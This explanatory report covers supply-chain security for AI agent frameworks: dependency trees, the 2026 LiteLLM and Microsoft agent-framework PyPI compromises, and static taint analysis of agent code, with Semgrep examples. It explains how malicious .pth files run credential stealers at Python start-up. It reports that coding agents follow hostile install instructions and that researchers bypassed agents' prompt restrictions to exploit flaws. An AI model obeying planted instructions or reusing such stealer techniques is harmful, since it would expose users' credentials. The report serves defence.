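# Software supply-chain security for AI agent frameworks: static analysis, software bills of materials and response to compromised libraries

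## What an agent framework depends on, and how that code reaches a running system

Software supply-chain security protects a program from harm that arrives through code and services its developers did not make, including the packages it contains, the tools that build it and the channels that deliver it. AI agents are exposed to this harm because most teams build them on an open-source agent framework, a software library for programs in which a language model chooses and runs actions through tools. The framework brings in many other packages, and all of that code runs alongside the keys the agent needs for its work. Defenders can examine code without running it (static analysis), keep a machine-readable inventory of components (a software bill of materials, or SBOM), and monitor code, permissions and running systems together in a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP). To use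 any of these well, they need to know what a framework pulls in and how it gets there.

### What a framework does

A language model produces text, and an agent framework supplies the loop that turns the text into action. The framework sends the model a task and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the reply names (such as a database query or a shell command) and sends back the result, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. OpenAI's Agents SDK also supports handoffs from one agent to another, checks on inputs and outputs, and points where a human can step in (OpenAI, 2026). LangGraph, from the company LangChain, is for agents that run for a long time and must keep their state; the company's better-known LangChain library runs its agents on LangGraph, according to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026). Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, CrewAI and Pydantic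 AI do similar work.

*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 51 popular frameworks for Python alone, but five of them accounted for over 93% of the downloads in April 2026. LangChain alone was downloaded 233 million times that month. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but they are still informative here because every fetch can bring in a tampered release.

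### From repository to workload

The source code for Microsoft's `agent-framework` Python package, for example, is in a GitHub repository, where maintainers review proposed changes and merge them. Someone with legitimate access can add harmful code there, as a contractor did at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap. An outsider can also break into the system that hosts the code, as happened to the PHP language project, where an attacker inserted two malicious commits. The catalogue *Supply chain threats* lists both incidents. It is part of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open industry specification for protecting software against tampering.

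The source then goes to a build runner, a machine that automatically tests, builds or publishes software. The runner packs the source into a release, which is a numbered version in installable form. Whoever controls the runner can add code that never appears in the repository. Attackers did this at SolarWinds, using an implant on the build platform that inserted malicious code during each build.

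Next, the runner or a maintainer uploads the release to a registry, the public service that distributes packages (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). The registry accepts the file because the uploader holds a valid credential, so a thief with the same credential can upload a package that has little to do with the repository. In the event-stream case on npm, the harmful release had no matching change in the source code, so a reviewer who read every line of the repository would have missed it. Packages can also be altered on mirrors, which are copies of a registry run by other parties. A researcher who set up mirrors of several popular registries could have served altered packages from them.

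A developer installs a package by typing its name in a command. A small typo may be enough to fetch a malicious package instead; someone once uploaded one with a name close to that of the JavaScript tool Browserify. The installer then chooses which version to fetch of the package and of everything it needs, a step called version resolution. By default, it generally takes the newest releases that satisfy all the stated version ranges, so the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

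Installing a package on a laptop or build runner can execute code before the package is used. npm packages may include scripts that run right after unpacking, and some Python packages run their own build code. This code runs with the permissions of the person or runner that started the install.

To deploy an agent, a build runner packs it, the Python interpreter and every installed package into a file system called a container image, then stores the image in a container registry. The cloud platform fetches the image from there and starts it as a workload, a running unit of software. Logan, writing for the security company Trend Micro, identifies three more weak points at this stage: the registry, a malicious image, and an exposed or misconfigured cluster (the group of machines on which containers run).

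The path has one more complication. SLSA applies the whole list of threats again to every package that the first one depends on.

### Direct and transitive dependencies

A direct dependency is a package that a project asks for by name. A transitive dependency arrives because some other package needs it. On 12 November 2026 the tree under Microsoft's framework began like this:

```
agent-framework 1.26.0
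└── agent-framework-core[all]   exactly 1.26.0
    ├── msgspec                 0.20.0 up to, not including, 0.23
    ├── opentelemetry-api       1.39.0 up to, not including, 2
    ├── pydantic                2 up to, not including, 3
    ├── python-dotenv           1 up to, not including, 2
    ├── pyyaml                  6.0 up to, not including, 7.0
    ├── regex                   2024.11.6 or anything later
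    ├── typing-extensions       4.16.0 up to, not including, 5
    └── integration packages    more than 20 in April 2026, among them:
        └── agent-framework-declarative
            └── powerfx
                └── pythonnet
```

Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026) lists one dependency, the core package at the same version, with "all" in brackets to request a set of optional integrations. Microsoft's *agent-framework-core 1.26.0* (2026) lists seven more packages that the core always requires. DepScope's *agent framework core* (2026), a snapshot from 28 April, lists more than twenty optional integrations, including connectors for Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Redis. Microsoft has since changed the set (its experimental Lab modules now need a separate install), but if it is still about the same size, installing this one package brings in about thirty, not counting the integrations'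 own dependencies.

The lowest branch exists only under some versions of Python. On Python 3.15 the installer leaves out powerfx because it needs a build of pythonnet that does not support that version, according to Microsoft's *agent-framework-declarative 1.5.1* (2026). Two machines that run the same command on the same day can therefore install different trees. The tree also changes over time. Core release 1.0.1, from April, required four packages, according to PyPI Stats' *agent-framework-core*; by November the core also required msgspec, pyyaml and regex. To count what one environment contains, a team can run a tool such as pipdeptree. Its *Usage patterns* describes two modes, one that prints the installed tree and one that works out the tree from the registry before installation.

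Version 0.26.0 of OpenAI's SDK, released on 24 November, has 13 direct dependencies, and LangGraph 1.2.24 has six. Both lists include pydantic, a library that checks the structure of data, and so does Microsoft's. Huang and colleagues found that 38 of the 51 frameworks they studied require pydantic, so a malicious release of it could reach most agent frameworks.

Few users would recognise every package in such a dependency tree. In *crewai-core*, LaLonde (2026) describes a component of CrewAI as "pulled in transitively" and says that end users do not normally install it directly. It has twelve direct dependencies of its own. Huang and colleagues counted 54 links between frameworks, excluding tests and examples. Of these, 40 existed only in source code, where one framework imports another without declaring it in its metadata. A program that reaches such an import stops with an error until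 somebody installs the missing package, quite possibly by hand and without adding it to the project's list of requirements.

### Lock files and container images

Huang and colleagues found that 35.0% of 1,223 dependency declarations named one exact version and 25.5% set no version limit. They reasonably treat this as a sign of fragility, but a loose range in a library isn't necessarily negligent. If two libraries required different exact versions of pydantic, no project could install both in the same environment. It is better to fix versions in the finished application, usually with a lock file.

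A lock file records the exact version of every package selected in one version resolution, including transitive dependencies, and usually a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the package file's contents. Later installs fetch those versions instead of looking for newer ones, and the installer stops if a downloaded file does not match its recorded hash. This keeps out malicious releases that appear after the team created the lock file, and it exposes files that someone has swapped. It does not ensure that the recorded releases were safe. A developer who refreshes the lock file while a malicious release is live adds that release to the project, and its hash will match. A lock file also helps only when the install command reads it, so one unpinned install in the recipe for a container image is enough to bypass it.

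Container images also freeze dependencies at build time, so every workload started from an image runs the versions the installer chose then. When attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many different models, the maintainers' official image was not affected because it pins its dependencies. Users who built images with an unpinned install during the hours those releases were available may have been affected, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). After PyPI withdraws a release, existing images that contain it keep their copies, and the platform continues to start them. Teams that want to know exactly which image they run refer to it by its digest, a hash of its contents, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image.

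### Vulnerable releases and malicious releases

A vulnerable release contains an accidental flaw, which does no harm until an attacker exploits it, so patching before then prevents any loss. A malicious release contains harmful code that an attacker added, and that code may act as soon as someone installs or runs the release. Upgrading afterwards removes the code, but the attacker keeps any data it has already sent out, and a stolen key keeps working until its owner revokes it.

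The US cybersecurity agency CISA cited a well-known example of each in its July 2026 guidance on open-source software (summarised in Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library used in a huge number of programs. After it was disclosed in December 2021, defenders rushed to patch it while attackers rushed to exploit it. In xz utils, a set of compression tools, a contributor who had spent years earning trust on the project planted a back door, which an engineer noticed in March 2024 before most systems had received it. The xz back door was designed to act only when its author connected, but malicious code in an agent framework can act sooner. In November 2026, the tampered releases of Microsoft's package ran a credential stealer whenever Python started, even if no program imported the package (Read,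 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, written for the security company Wiz).

Always updating to the newest version lowers the risk from accidental flaws but raises the risk from malicious releases, because the teams that update first are the first to be compromised. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that flaws in the packages language-model projects use tend to be more severe than those in the wider Python ecosystem. An earlier study that *YUL* (2026) cites found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues.

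### Why agent frameworks are attractive targets

Nearly everything so far applies equally to conventional software, such as an online shop. The incidents in SLSA's catalogue all come from such software, and several of the packages that OpenAI's SDK depends on (requests, urllib3, starlette, websockets) are widely used in web programming. Agent frameworks differ mostly in degree, though one or two of the differences are in kind.

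The most obvious reason to attack an agent framework is to steal credentials. Microsoft's instructions tell developers to put their OpenAI or Azure keys in environment variables or in a file named `.env`, and OpenAI's examples also expect a key in an environment variable. Python does not isolate packages that run in the same process, so any package in the dependency tree can read those values. A web application often keeps its database password in the same place, but an agent tends to hold more credentials, including a model key, which a thief can use at the owner's expense, and access to each service on which the agent acts. The malicious LiteLLM code searched for cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and the malicious Microsoft Agent Framework releases targeted credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases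 Poisoned With Credential Stealer*).

Integrations add to both the dependency tree and the set of keys. Developers usually add web framework plug-ins one at a time, whereas Microsoft's standard command installs every integration. Microsoft also offers a "selective install" of the core plus chosen connectors, which it recommends for lightweight environments. For a team that needs two connectors out of twenty, this is probably the easiest security measure to adopt.

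New releases come out quickly. Microsoft published 33 stable releases of its framework between 2 April and 12 November 2026, about one a week. OpenAI had published 80 releases of its SDK in 2026 by 24 November, and LangGraph had reached 41 stable ones by 20 November. Popular JavaScript packages can move at a similar pace, but it still leaves reviewers little time and gets users used to upgrading without reading what changed. Users are also spread across many versions. The most downloaded version of OpenAI's SDK made up only 5.5% of a quarter's downloads in pepy.tech's *openai-agents* (2026), and LangGraph's made up 15.4% in pepy.tech's *langgraph* (2026). A large organisation may well run several versions at once.

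The clearest difference in kind between an agent and an ordinary web application is that the agent has permission to run code. OpenAI's sandbox agents inspect files, run commands and apply patches inside a container or a similar enclosure, which limits the commands that the model issues. But the framework and its dependencies run in the process that started the agent, with all of that process's rights, so the sandbox does not contain a malicious package there. Such a package is also harder to detect. A monitor can treat a shell as an alarm in an ordinary web application, which seldom needs to open one, but an agent may open shells as part of its routine work.

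Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf, remove a human check from installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that they follow installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning the package names, sources or versions, even though the same models detected the attacks when asked to look. In *YUL*'s tests, coding agents declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. Models have also recommended packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. An earlier study cited in *PackMonitor* (2026) found that 19.7% of recommended names were invented, but that figure comes from older models and is a poor guide to current ones.

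The vendor Bloom Security found that AI agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and close to 350 on some developers' machines. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, notes that these figures exclude each package's own dependencies. Bloom has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and its customers may not be typical. The exposure extends well beyond agent projects, since a coding agent working on an online shop installs packages in the same way.

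## How agent libraries have been compromised

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM to PyPI, and on 17 November somebody did the same with Microsoft's `agent-framework`. Both packages were genuine and widely used. The harmful code, a credential stealer, was in the PyPI releases but not in the packages' public source repositories.

Malware on PyPI usually arrives as a new package, often with a name close to that of a popular one, and its author has to hope that people install it, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A tampered release of an established package, by contrast, is fetched automatically by every build that asks for the newest version. Such builds accounted for close to half of all LiteLLM installs.

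### From a vulnerability scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, sometimes as a transitive dependency of an agent framework or a tool server (a program that offers tools to an agent). Daniel Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depend on it (cited in Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*).

The attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches software for known flaws. Trivy's GitHub repository contained a misconfigured workflow, a set of steps that GitHub runs automatically. The workflow used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs the steps with the project's own privileges whenever anyone proposes a change. Outsiders who can influence the commands in such a workflow, for instance through the title of a proposed change, can reach the project's secrets. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid this trigger. Akamai reports that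 someone exploited Trivy's workflow to steal a personal access token, and that three weeks later, on 19 March, the hacking group TeamPCP used the token against Trivy.

LiteLLM's maintainers ran the security scanner Trivy in their build pipeline, which gave it access to the pipeline's secrets. A compromised version of Trivy exposed an API token that could publish LiteLLM releases on PyPI. The attackers used the token to upload their files directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. PyPI treats the link to Trivy as established, but LiteLLM's maintainers wrote in late March, while still investigating, only that they believed the compromise had started with Trivy.

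The LiteLLM compromise came late in a longer campaign. The attackers had already attacked npm, the internal GitHub of Aqua Security (the developer of Trivy), and the security company Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs. Three days after LiteLLM, they attacked telnyx, a telephony library on PyPI.

The first malicious release, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. The attackers had put their code in `proxy_server.py`, part of LiteLLM's gateway, a server that teams can run between their programs and the models. Python runs the code in that file only when something loads it, so a program that used LiteLLM purely as a library may never have triggered the stealer. The second release, 1.82.8, followed at 10:52 UTC, according to Integrity360's timeline. It kept the same code in the gateway but removed this limit by adding a new file, `litellm_init.pth`.

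The stealer searched for the keys, tokens and passwords described earlier. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained "litellm" but did not belong to the project, so a quick look at the network log might not have raised suspicion. It also spread to container clusters managed with Kubernetes, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

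### How a .pth file runs code

Python keeps installed packages in a folder called `site-packages`. A file in that folder whose name ends in `.pth` normally lists directories, one per line. When the interpreter (the program that runs Python code) starts, it reads the file and adds those directories to the places it searches for packages. However, if a line begins with `import`, Python executes the line instead of treating it as a directory.

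An attacker only needs the installer to copy one small file into the right folder, as it does with every file in a package. From then on, Python runs the attacker's line each time it starts in that environment, before the user's own program begins and even if nobody imports the package. In an environment with the Microsoft releases, the stealer ran on any launch of Python, "including pip itself", as Endor Labs explained in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) adds two more everyday triggers, a test suite and the background process a code editor uses to check code.

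Asking which teams use a library can understate exposure. A developer who installed `agent-framework` for an experiment and then forgot about it was as exposed as one who ran agents with it all day. PyPI describes the LiteLLM malware as running on install. In practice, that is close to accurate for version 1.82.8, because the next Python command run in the same environment would start the malware.

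Python reads a `.pth` file only when it starts from the environment that contains the file. Many developers give each project its own virtual environment with a separate `site-packages` folder, so Python doesn't read the file when it starts from another project's environment. This separation limits what can start the stealer, but once the stealer is running, it can read the user's files anywhere on the machine.

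### How a bug exposed the LiteLLM releases

The start-up file in version 1.82.8 launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process ran the same file as it started and launched another, which did the same. The number of processes grew exponentially until the machine crashed, which programmers call a fork bomb. According to Integrity360, this happened on a computer at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers traced the crash to LiteLLM at 11:48 UTC.

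Callum McMahon investigated the malware with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and reported it to PyPI. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes from the published transcripts. Claude examined a fresh download in an isolated container, found a start-up file of about 34 kilobytes, confirmed that PyPI was still offering the release and suggested whom to contact there. By 12:30 UTC, FutureSearch had found that version 1.82.7 was also malicious.

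The attackers tried to slow the response. Hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub issue about the malware, and somebody using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely fully taken over the author's accounts. PyPI still received 13 reports through its malware-reporting button.

Accounts of how long the compromised LiteLLM releases were available differ by a factor of about four. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, and Hnyk counted downloads over a 46-minute window. PyPI, which quarantined the releases, says it did so 2 hours and 32 minutes after they were uploaded. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean the releases were available for almost three hours.

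PyPI's figure is the best of these, and the shorter ones cannot be right. A 46-minute exposure starting at 10:39 UTC would have ended at 11:25, before FutureSearch found the malware, and McMahon's fresh download shows that 1.82.8 was still available afterwards. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be just before noon, and took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act on it. The exposure would therefore have ended at about 13:11 UTC.

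The maintainers' page offers user-contributed scripts that search build logs for the malicious releases. As published, the scripts cover only jobs that started by 12:44 UTC, so a team that changed the date in them but kept the hours could miss installs from nearly half an hour of the exposure. The maintainers' written advice is safer because it covers everything up to 16:00 UTC.

The number of downloads also depends on the period measured. Hnyk counted 46,996 in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. PyPI's total averages about 780 a minute, compared with a normal rate of roughly 1,700 for all LiteLLM releases. From this PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and took the latest. Hnyk found that 88% of the packages depending on LiteLLM declared it in a way that allowed the malicious releases. Both download figures include repeated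 fetches by automated builds and surely some downloads by researchers and scanners examining the malware, so neither is a count of victims.

PyPI's quarantine blocked the whole LiteLLM project, including the good releases, and PyPI had lifted it by 20:15 UTC. The maintainers stopped publishing while they compared older releases, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, with the matching source code. They found no sign of tampering in any release they checked. On 30 March, they published 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline.

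### Microsoft Agent Framework

Nearly eight months later, an attacker used the same kind of start-up file against Microsoft's `agent-framework`, a meta-package that contains little code itself and mainly installs the framework's other packages. The last legitimate release, 1.26.0, came out on 12 November. The malicious 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, and 1.26.2 followed at 21:08.

Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's scanners detected each release within three minutes of publication. Removal took longer. The first release was gone by 21:13 UTC, but the second was by then the latest version, so anyone who then installed the package without pinning a version still got the stealer. Both were gone by roughly 21:20 according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, or by about 21:30 according to Read's timeline for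 Wiz. The exposure therefore lasted 45 to 55 minutes.

KBY Technologies considers the second upload the most important detail of the incident. By its account, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after 1.26.1 had been withdrawn, so withdrawing the first release had not removed the attacker's ability to publish. The removal of a bad release is therefore weak evidence that an incident is over.

#### What the stealer collected

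In version 1.26.1, the start-up file, `agent_framework_meta.pth`, contained a single line that imported one of the package's modules, which started the stealer. The stealer detached itself from the program that had triggered it so that it could keep running after that program ended. It also set a marker to stop its own child processes from starting it again, a precaution that LiteLLM's attackers had missed. Its files and functions had names that suggested ordinary telemetry, the usage data that many software kits send to their makers. Applications kept working normally because the malicious releases still installed the genuine 1.26.0 core.

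The stealer looked first for credentials already on the machine. It gathered environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET, AZURE or OPENAI, and it read the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes. It copied up to 60 files where developer tools store logins, including those of the Azure command line, Git, Docker, npm and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also looked for an agent's `.env` file in the folders where containers commonly keep an application.

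The stealer then tried to obtain new credentials, which is less common and harder to clean up after. Azure can give a workload a managed identity, which lets its programs request access tokens without storing a password. The stealer requested such tokens for 12 Azure services, including file storage, the secrets vault and the AI services. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build system, it requested an identity token that the attacker could exchange for access to Azure. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that this last request was malformed and would have failed. The build job's own access token could still have leaked from jobs that pass it in an environment variable.

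The attacker improved the stealer between the two uploads. Version 1.26.2 could also request identity tokens inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, in any workflow with permission to issue them. If a company's Azure account trusts that workflow, the token gives access to the account without a stored secret. The new version also raised the limit on copied files from 60 to 80. It used different file names, including `af_runtime_diag.pth`, so a search for the first release's files would have missed it.

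These targets suggest that the attacker was mainly after build runners and Azure workloads. Developers' laptops were also exposed, but a build job often has permission to deploy software or publish packages, and it starts Python unattended. Aikido likewise expects most of the damage to be in automated builds that ran a fresh install during those 45 minutes.

#### How many victims there were

Each run of the stealer sent its results in one web request to a public service that programmers use to inspect such requests. The attacker used the service's free tier without an account. On that tier, an address accepts at most 100 requests and expires after seven days. The stealer did not retry failed requests and had no second address. Read confirmed the use of the free tier and found that the service had captured at most 50 requests.

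That number is small for an official Microsoft package, but plausible. The package gets about 190,000 downloads a month, so an average 45 minutes would bring about 200, and some of those users had pinned an older version. The number of affected machines could be well below 50, because the stealer ran every time Python started and one busy build runner could have sent several requests. It could also be higher. When JFrog checked the address, it was returning rate-limit errors, so some machines may have run the stealer without their data arriving. Those errors are hard to reconcile with Read's figure, since the service normally returns them only after 100 requests.

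Even if few companies are affected, the harm to each could be serious, because a single request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account, its build system and the packages it publishes.

#### What Microsoft has said about the cause

Taylor (2026) gave the company's account on 25 November in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, reporting that somebody had uploaded the two releases without authorisation. The malicious code was in the published packages but not in the repository. It affected only the meta-package, and not the framework's other Python packages, its .NET version or the older Semantic Kernel library. Taylor did not say how the attacker had obtained the right to publish.

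Outside evidence suggests how version 1.26.1 may have reached PyPI but does not settle it. Read found no tag or release for 1.26.1 in Microsoft's repository and concluded that somebody may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly (a later section covers how a scanner can recognise such a release). This is consistent with a stolen PyPI credential, but also with other explanations. The Register, a technology news site, suspected that an intruder had reached an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but nobody had confirmed this when KBY Technologies reviewed the case on 22 November.

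Microsoft also took the framework's repository offline, and Taylor wrote that it would stay unavailable until the company was confident it could be restored safely. If the malicious code was never in the repository, this may have been a precaution, or Microsoft may not yet have ruled out that the attacker had access to it. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) still gave no date for the repository's return. While it was offline, users could not compare the packages on PyPI with the official source or read the project's discussion of the incident there.

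### Three further cases from May and June

Between the two incidents, attackers compromised several other libraries for building agents or the services around them. Three of these attacks show how much the details can vary.

StepSecurity, a security company, reports that an attacker used stolen credentials to publish three malicious releases of durabletask, Microsoft's official kit for Azure Durable Functions, a service for long-running tasks in the cloud. The package has over 400,000 downloads a month. Read mentions the case in his account of `agent-framework` but has found no link between the two. Another compromised package, mistralai, is the Python library for the models of the French company Mistral AI. According to Tom's Hardware, its malicious release downloaded a second program whose name resembled that of Hugging Face's Transformers library, presumably to avoid notice on a machine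 used for AI work. In the third case, the maintainer of the agent framework pantheon-agents lost control of a PyPI account in June. Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h* reproduces the advisory.

| Package | Route in | Trigger | Target | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| durabletask 1.4.1 to 1.4.3 (19 May 2026) | Stolen PyPI token | 14 added lines of Python, which load a larger program | Secrets for every major cloud provider | – (three uploads within 35 minutes) |
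| mistralai 2.4.6 (May 2026) | – | Importing the package | Credentials | – |
| pantheon-agents 0.6.1 and 0.6.2 (June 2026) | Stolen long-lived PyPI token | A `.pth` file, at every start of Python | Environment variables, cloud credentials, SSH keys, PyPI and npm logins | – |

A dash marks a detail without a firm source. The 35 minutes for durabletask is how long the attacker took to upload three releases, and the exposure may have been longer.

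Which machines an attack reaches depends on what triggers it. The malicious code in mistralai ran when a program imported the library, so a machine that had installed the library but never used it was probably safe. The code in pantheon-agents ran as soon as Python started. Its stealer was written in JavaScript, so the start-up file first downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript. An unexpected copy of Bun on a Python machine was therefore one of the clearer traces of the attack.

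Only the compromised mistralai release went beyond theft. Its second program avoided systems set to Russian and, under certain geographic conditions, could try to delete every file on the machine. Microsoft, which investigated the release, still classed it primarily as a credential stealer.

### What the incidents have in common

The decisive step in the attacks on LiteLLM, durabletask and pantheon-agents, where investigators know how the attackers got in, was the theft of a publishing credential. The same is a reasonable guess for `agent-framework`. The attackers did not have to find a flaw in the library or persuade a maintainer to accept a bad change. PyPI tokens are typically long-lived, so a thief can wait months before using one. LiteLLM and telnyx have since moved to PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives an approved build workflow a short-lived token.

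Stolen credentials also lead to further compromises. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware on a developer's machine finds tokens for PyPI or GitHub, and attackers use them to tamper with the packages that developer maintains. LiteLLM is an example, since its token leaked through a compromised tool. The stealers in pantheon-agents and `agent-framework` both searched for npm logins, and the one in pantheon-agents also took the file where Python developers keep their PyPI tokens. One maintainer can be responsible for many packages, and the pantheon-agents advisory lists eight other projects by the same person that the campaign hit.

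The source repository was clean in at least four of the five cases. Attackers who hold a publishing token can release a malicious package without changing the source. People who installed LiteLLM or pantheon-agents directly from GitHub were unaffected. But repositories can also be compromised. On 5 June, hours after a malicious commit, GitHub's automatic abuse detection disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations, according to StepSecurity, which checked each one.

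Where good figures exist, exposure lasted under an hour for `agent-framework`, two and a half hours for LiteLLM, and 3 hours and 42 minutes for telnyx. PyPI quarantined telnyx through an automatic system that reports from trusted researchers can trigger, but almost two hours passed between the first report and the quarantine. Endor Labs detected the Microsoft releases in three minutes each, which also indicates that scanners can recognise a malicious release well before the registry stops offering it. During that gap, only users whose own tools block the release have any protection.

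How long a malicious release stays available is a poor guide to the harm it does. LiteLLM's malicious releases were available for about three times as long as Microsoft's but had roughly 600 times as many downloads, mostly because LiteLLM is the more popular package. This estimate assumes that Microsoft's package was downloaded at its usual rate that evening.

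## Finding exploitable flaws in agent framework code by static analysis

Agent frameworks also contain accidental flaws, which an attacker can exploit without tampering with the package. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 such flaws, reported across 77 projects for building and running language-model software. Static analysis can find some of these flaws before an attacker does, both in a framework and in the code a team writes around it. However, the main tools' default rules seem to miss most flaws in agent software. Rules written for agents find far more, but they also raise many false alarms.

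### How an analyser follows data through a program

An analyser first parses the source code into trees of its parts (a function, a call inside it, the arguments of that call). From these trees it builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It also traces data flow by linking each place where a variable receives a value to the places where the program uses that value.

Taint analysis uses all of this to find places where untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. Untrusted data enters the program at a source, such as a web form. The dangerous operation is called a sink, and a typical one is Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. A sanitiser is a check or conversion that makes the data safe for a particular sink. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted, along with every value the program computes from it, and reports a flaw if a tainted value reaches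 a sink without going through a sanitiser.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tool servers. Its sources are the arguments an agent passes to a tool, and its sinks are functions that run shell commands, fetch web addresses or open files. Each type of sink needs its own sanitiser. For example, escaping special characters protects a shell command but doesn't stop a tool from fetching an address inside the company's network.

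A large program has too many possible routes to check one by one, so some analysers work from both ends. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name for software that uses language models. The tool collects the set of functions that tainted data can reach and the set from which data can flow into a sink. Any complete path has to pass through functions in both sets, so the tool looks for paths only in their overlap.

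### A worked example

Suppose an agent answers simple arithmetic questions by asking a model for a sum and then evaluating the reply:

```python
def answer(question):
    reply = model.ask("Write one sum, such as 2 + 3, for: " + question)
    return eval(reply)
```

If the reply is `2 + 3`, the function returns 5. But `eval()` accepts any Python expression, so a user who talks the model into replying with something else can run code with the agent's permissions. This rule, in the format of the analyser Semgrep, flags the last line:

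```yaml
rules:
  - id: model-output-to-eval
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Model output reaches eval()
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: model.ask(...)
    pattern-sinks:
      - pattern: eval(...)
    pattern-sanitizers:
      - pattern: float(...)
```

Semgrep taints the result of `model.ask()`, follows the taint into the variable `reply` and reports the line where `reply` enters `eval()`. Adding "reply only with a sum" to the prompt would not silence the alarm, and it shouldn't, because a hostile question may override the instruction. A real fix is to ask for plain numbers and let ordinary code do the adding:

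```python
def answer(question):
    reply = model.ask("List the numbers to add, with spaces between, for: " + question)
    return sum(float(part) for part in reply.split())
```

Here `float()` either converts text to a number or stops with an error, so nothing in the reply can run as code. The program no longer calls `eval()`, so the rule reports nothing.

The list of sanitisers matters more in programs that have to keep the sink. BiSheng, an open-source agent platform, checks input against a strict pattern before calling `eval()` and lets through only certain numeric values. An analyser will raise a false alarm there until someone lists the check as a sanitiser. It is worse to list a function called `clean()` that doesn't make the text safe, because the rule will then miss a real flaw.

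### Why agents are harder to analyse

Most rules for web software treat the web request as the source. In an agent, the user's text goes to a model, often on another company's servers, and different text comes back, with no code in between for the analyser to follow. The analyser can either drop the taint there and miss the flaw, or taint every reply and raise alarms about replies to prompts that no outsider can influence.

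TaintP2X (He et al.) marks model replies as tainted, then tries to filter out false alarms. Its list of taint sources starts with 97 functions that return a model's output, 49 from model providers and 48 from intermediaries such as LangChain and LiteLLM. Many developers wrap these functions in their own, so TaintP2X uses a language model to find the wrappers and add them to the list. It then discards any source whose prompt consists entirely of fixed text.

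Agents also choose their tools at run time. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a flaw in a popular open-source agent. The agent's code looked up a tool by the name in the model's reply and called that tool's `run` method, and one of the tools passed part of its input to `eval()`. Because the tool's name is known only at run time, a call graph may not link the line that calls `run` to the function that calls `eval()`.

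Another difficulty is that text can become an instruction when it enters a prompt. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an advisory for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, in which a folder's name went into the system prompt. A conventional rule would not flag a folder name in a string. Static analysis also has no dependable sanitiser to look for. A programmer can escape a quotation mark so that a database always reads it as data, but there is no known way to make a model reliably treat natural language as data.

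Many agent developers rely on instructions in the prompt to make the model refuse risky requests. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found 34 flaws in agents and exploited all of them, although in 14 cases they first had to write prompts that bypassed the model's restrictions. An analyser is therefore right not to treat such instructions as sanitisers.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that 37% of the advisories it studied combined weaknesses such as prompt manipulation, weak handling of model output and too much authority to act. A rule that checks for one weakness at a time may find only part of such a flaw or underrate its severity.

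### LangChain's serialization flaw

LangChain can save an object as structured text (serialization) and rebuild it later (deserialization). It marks its own saved objects with the key `lc`. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the saving functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape this key when it appeared in other data. An attacker who got a dictionary with an `lc` key into the saved data could make LangChain load it as one of its own objects.

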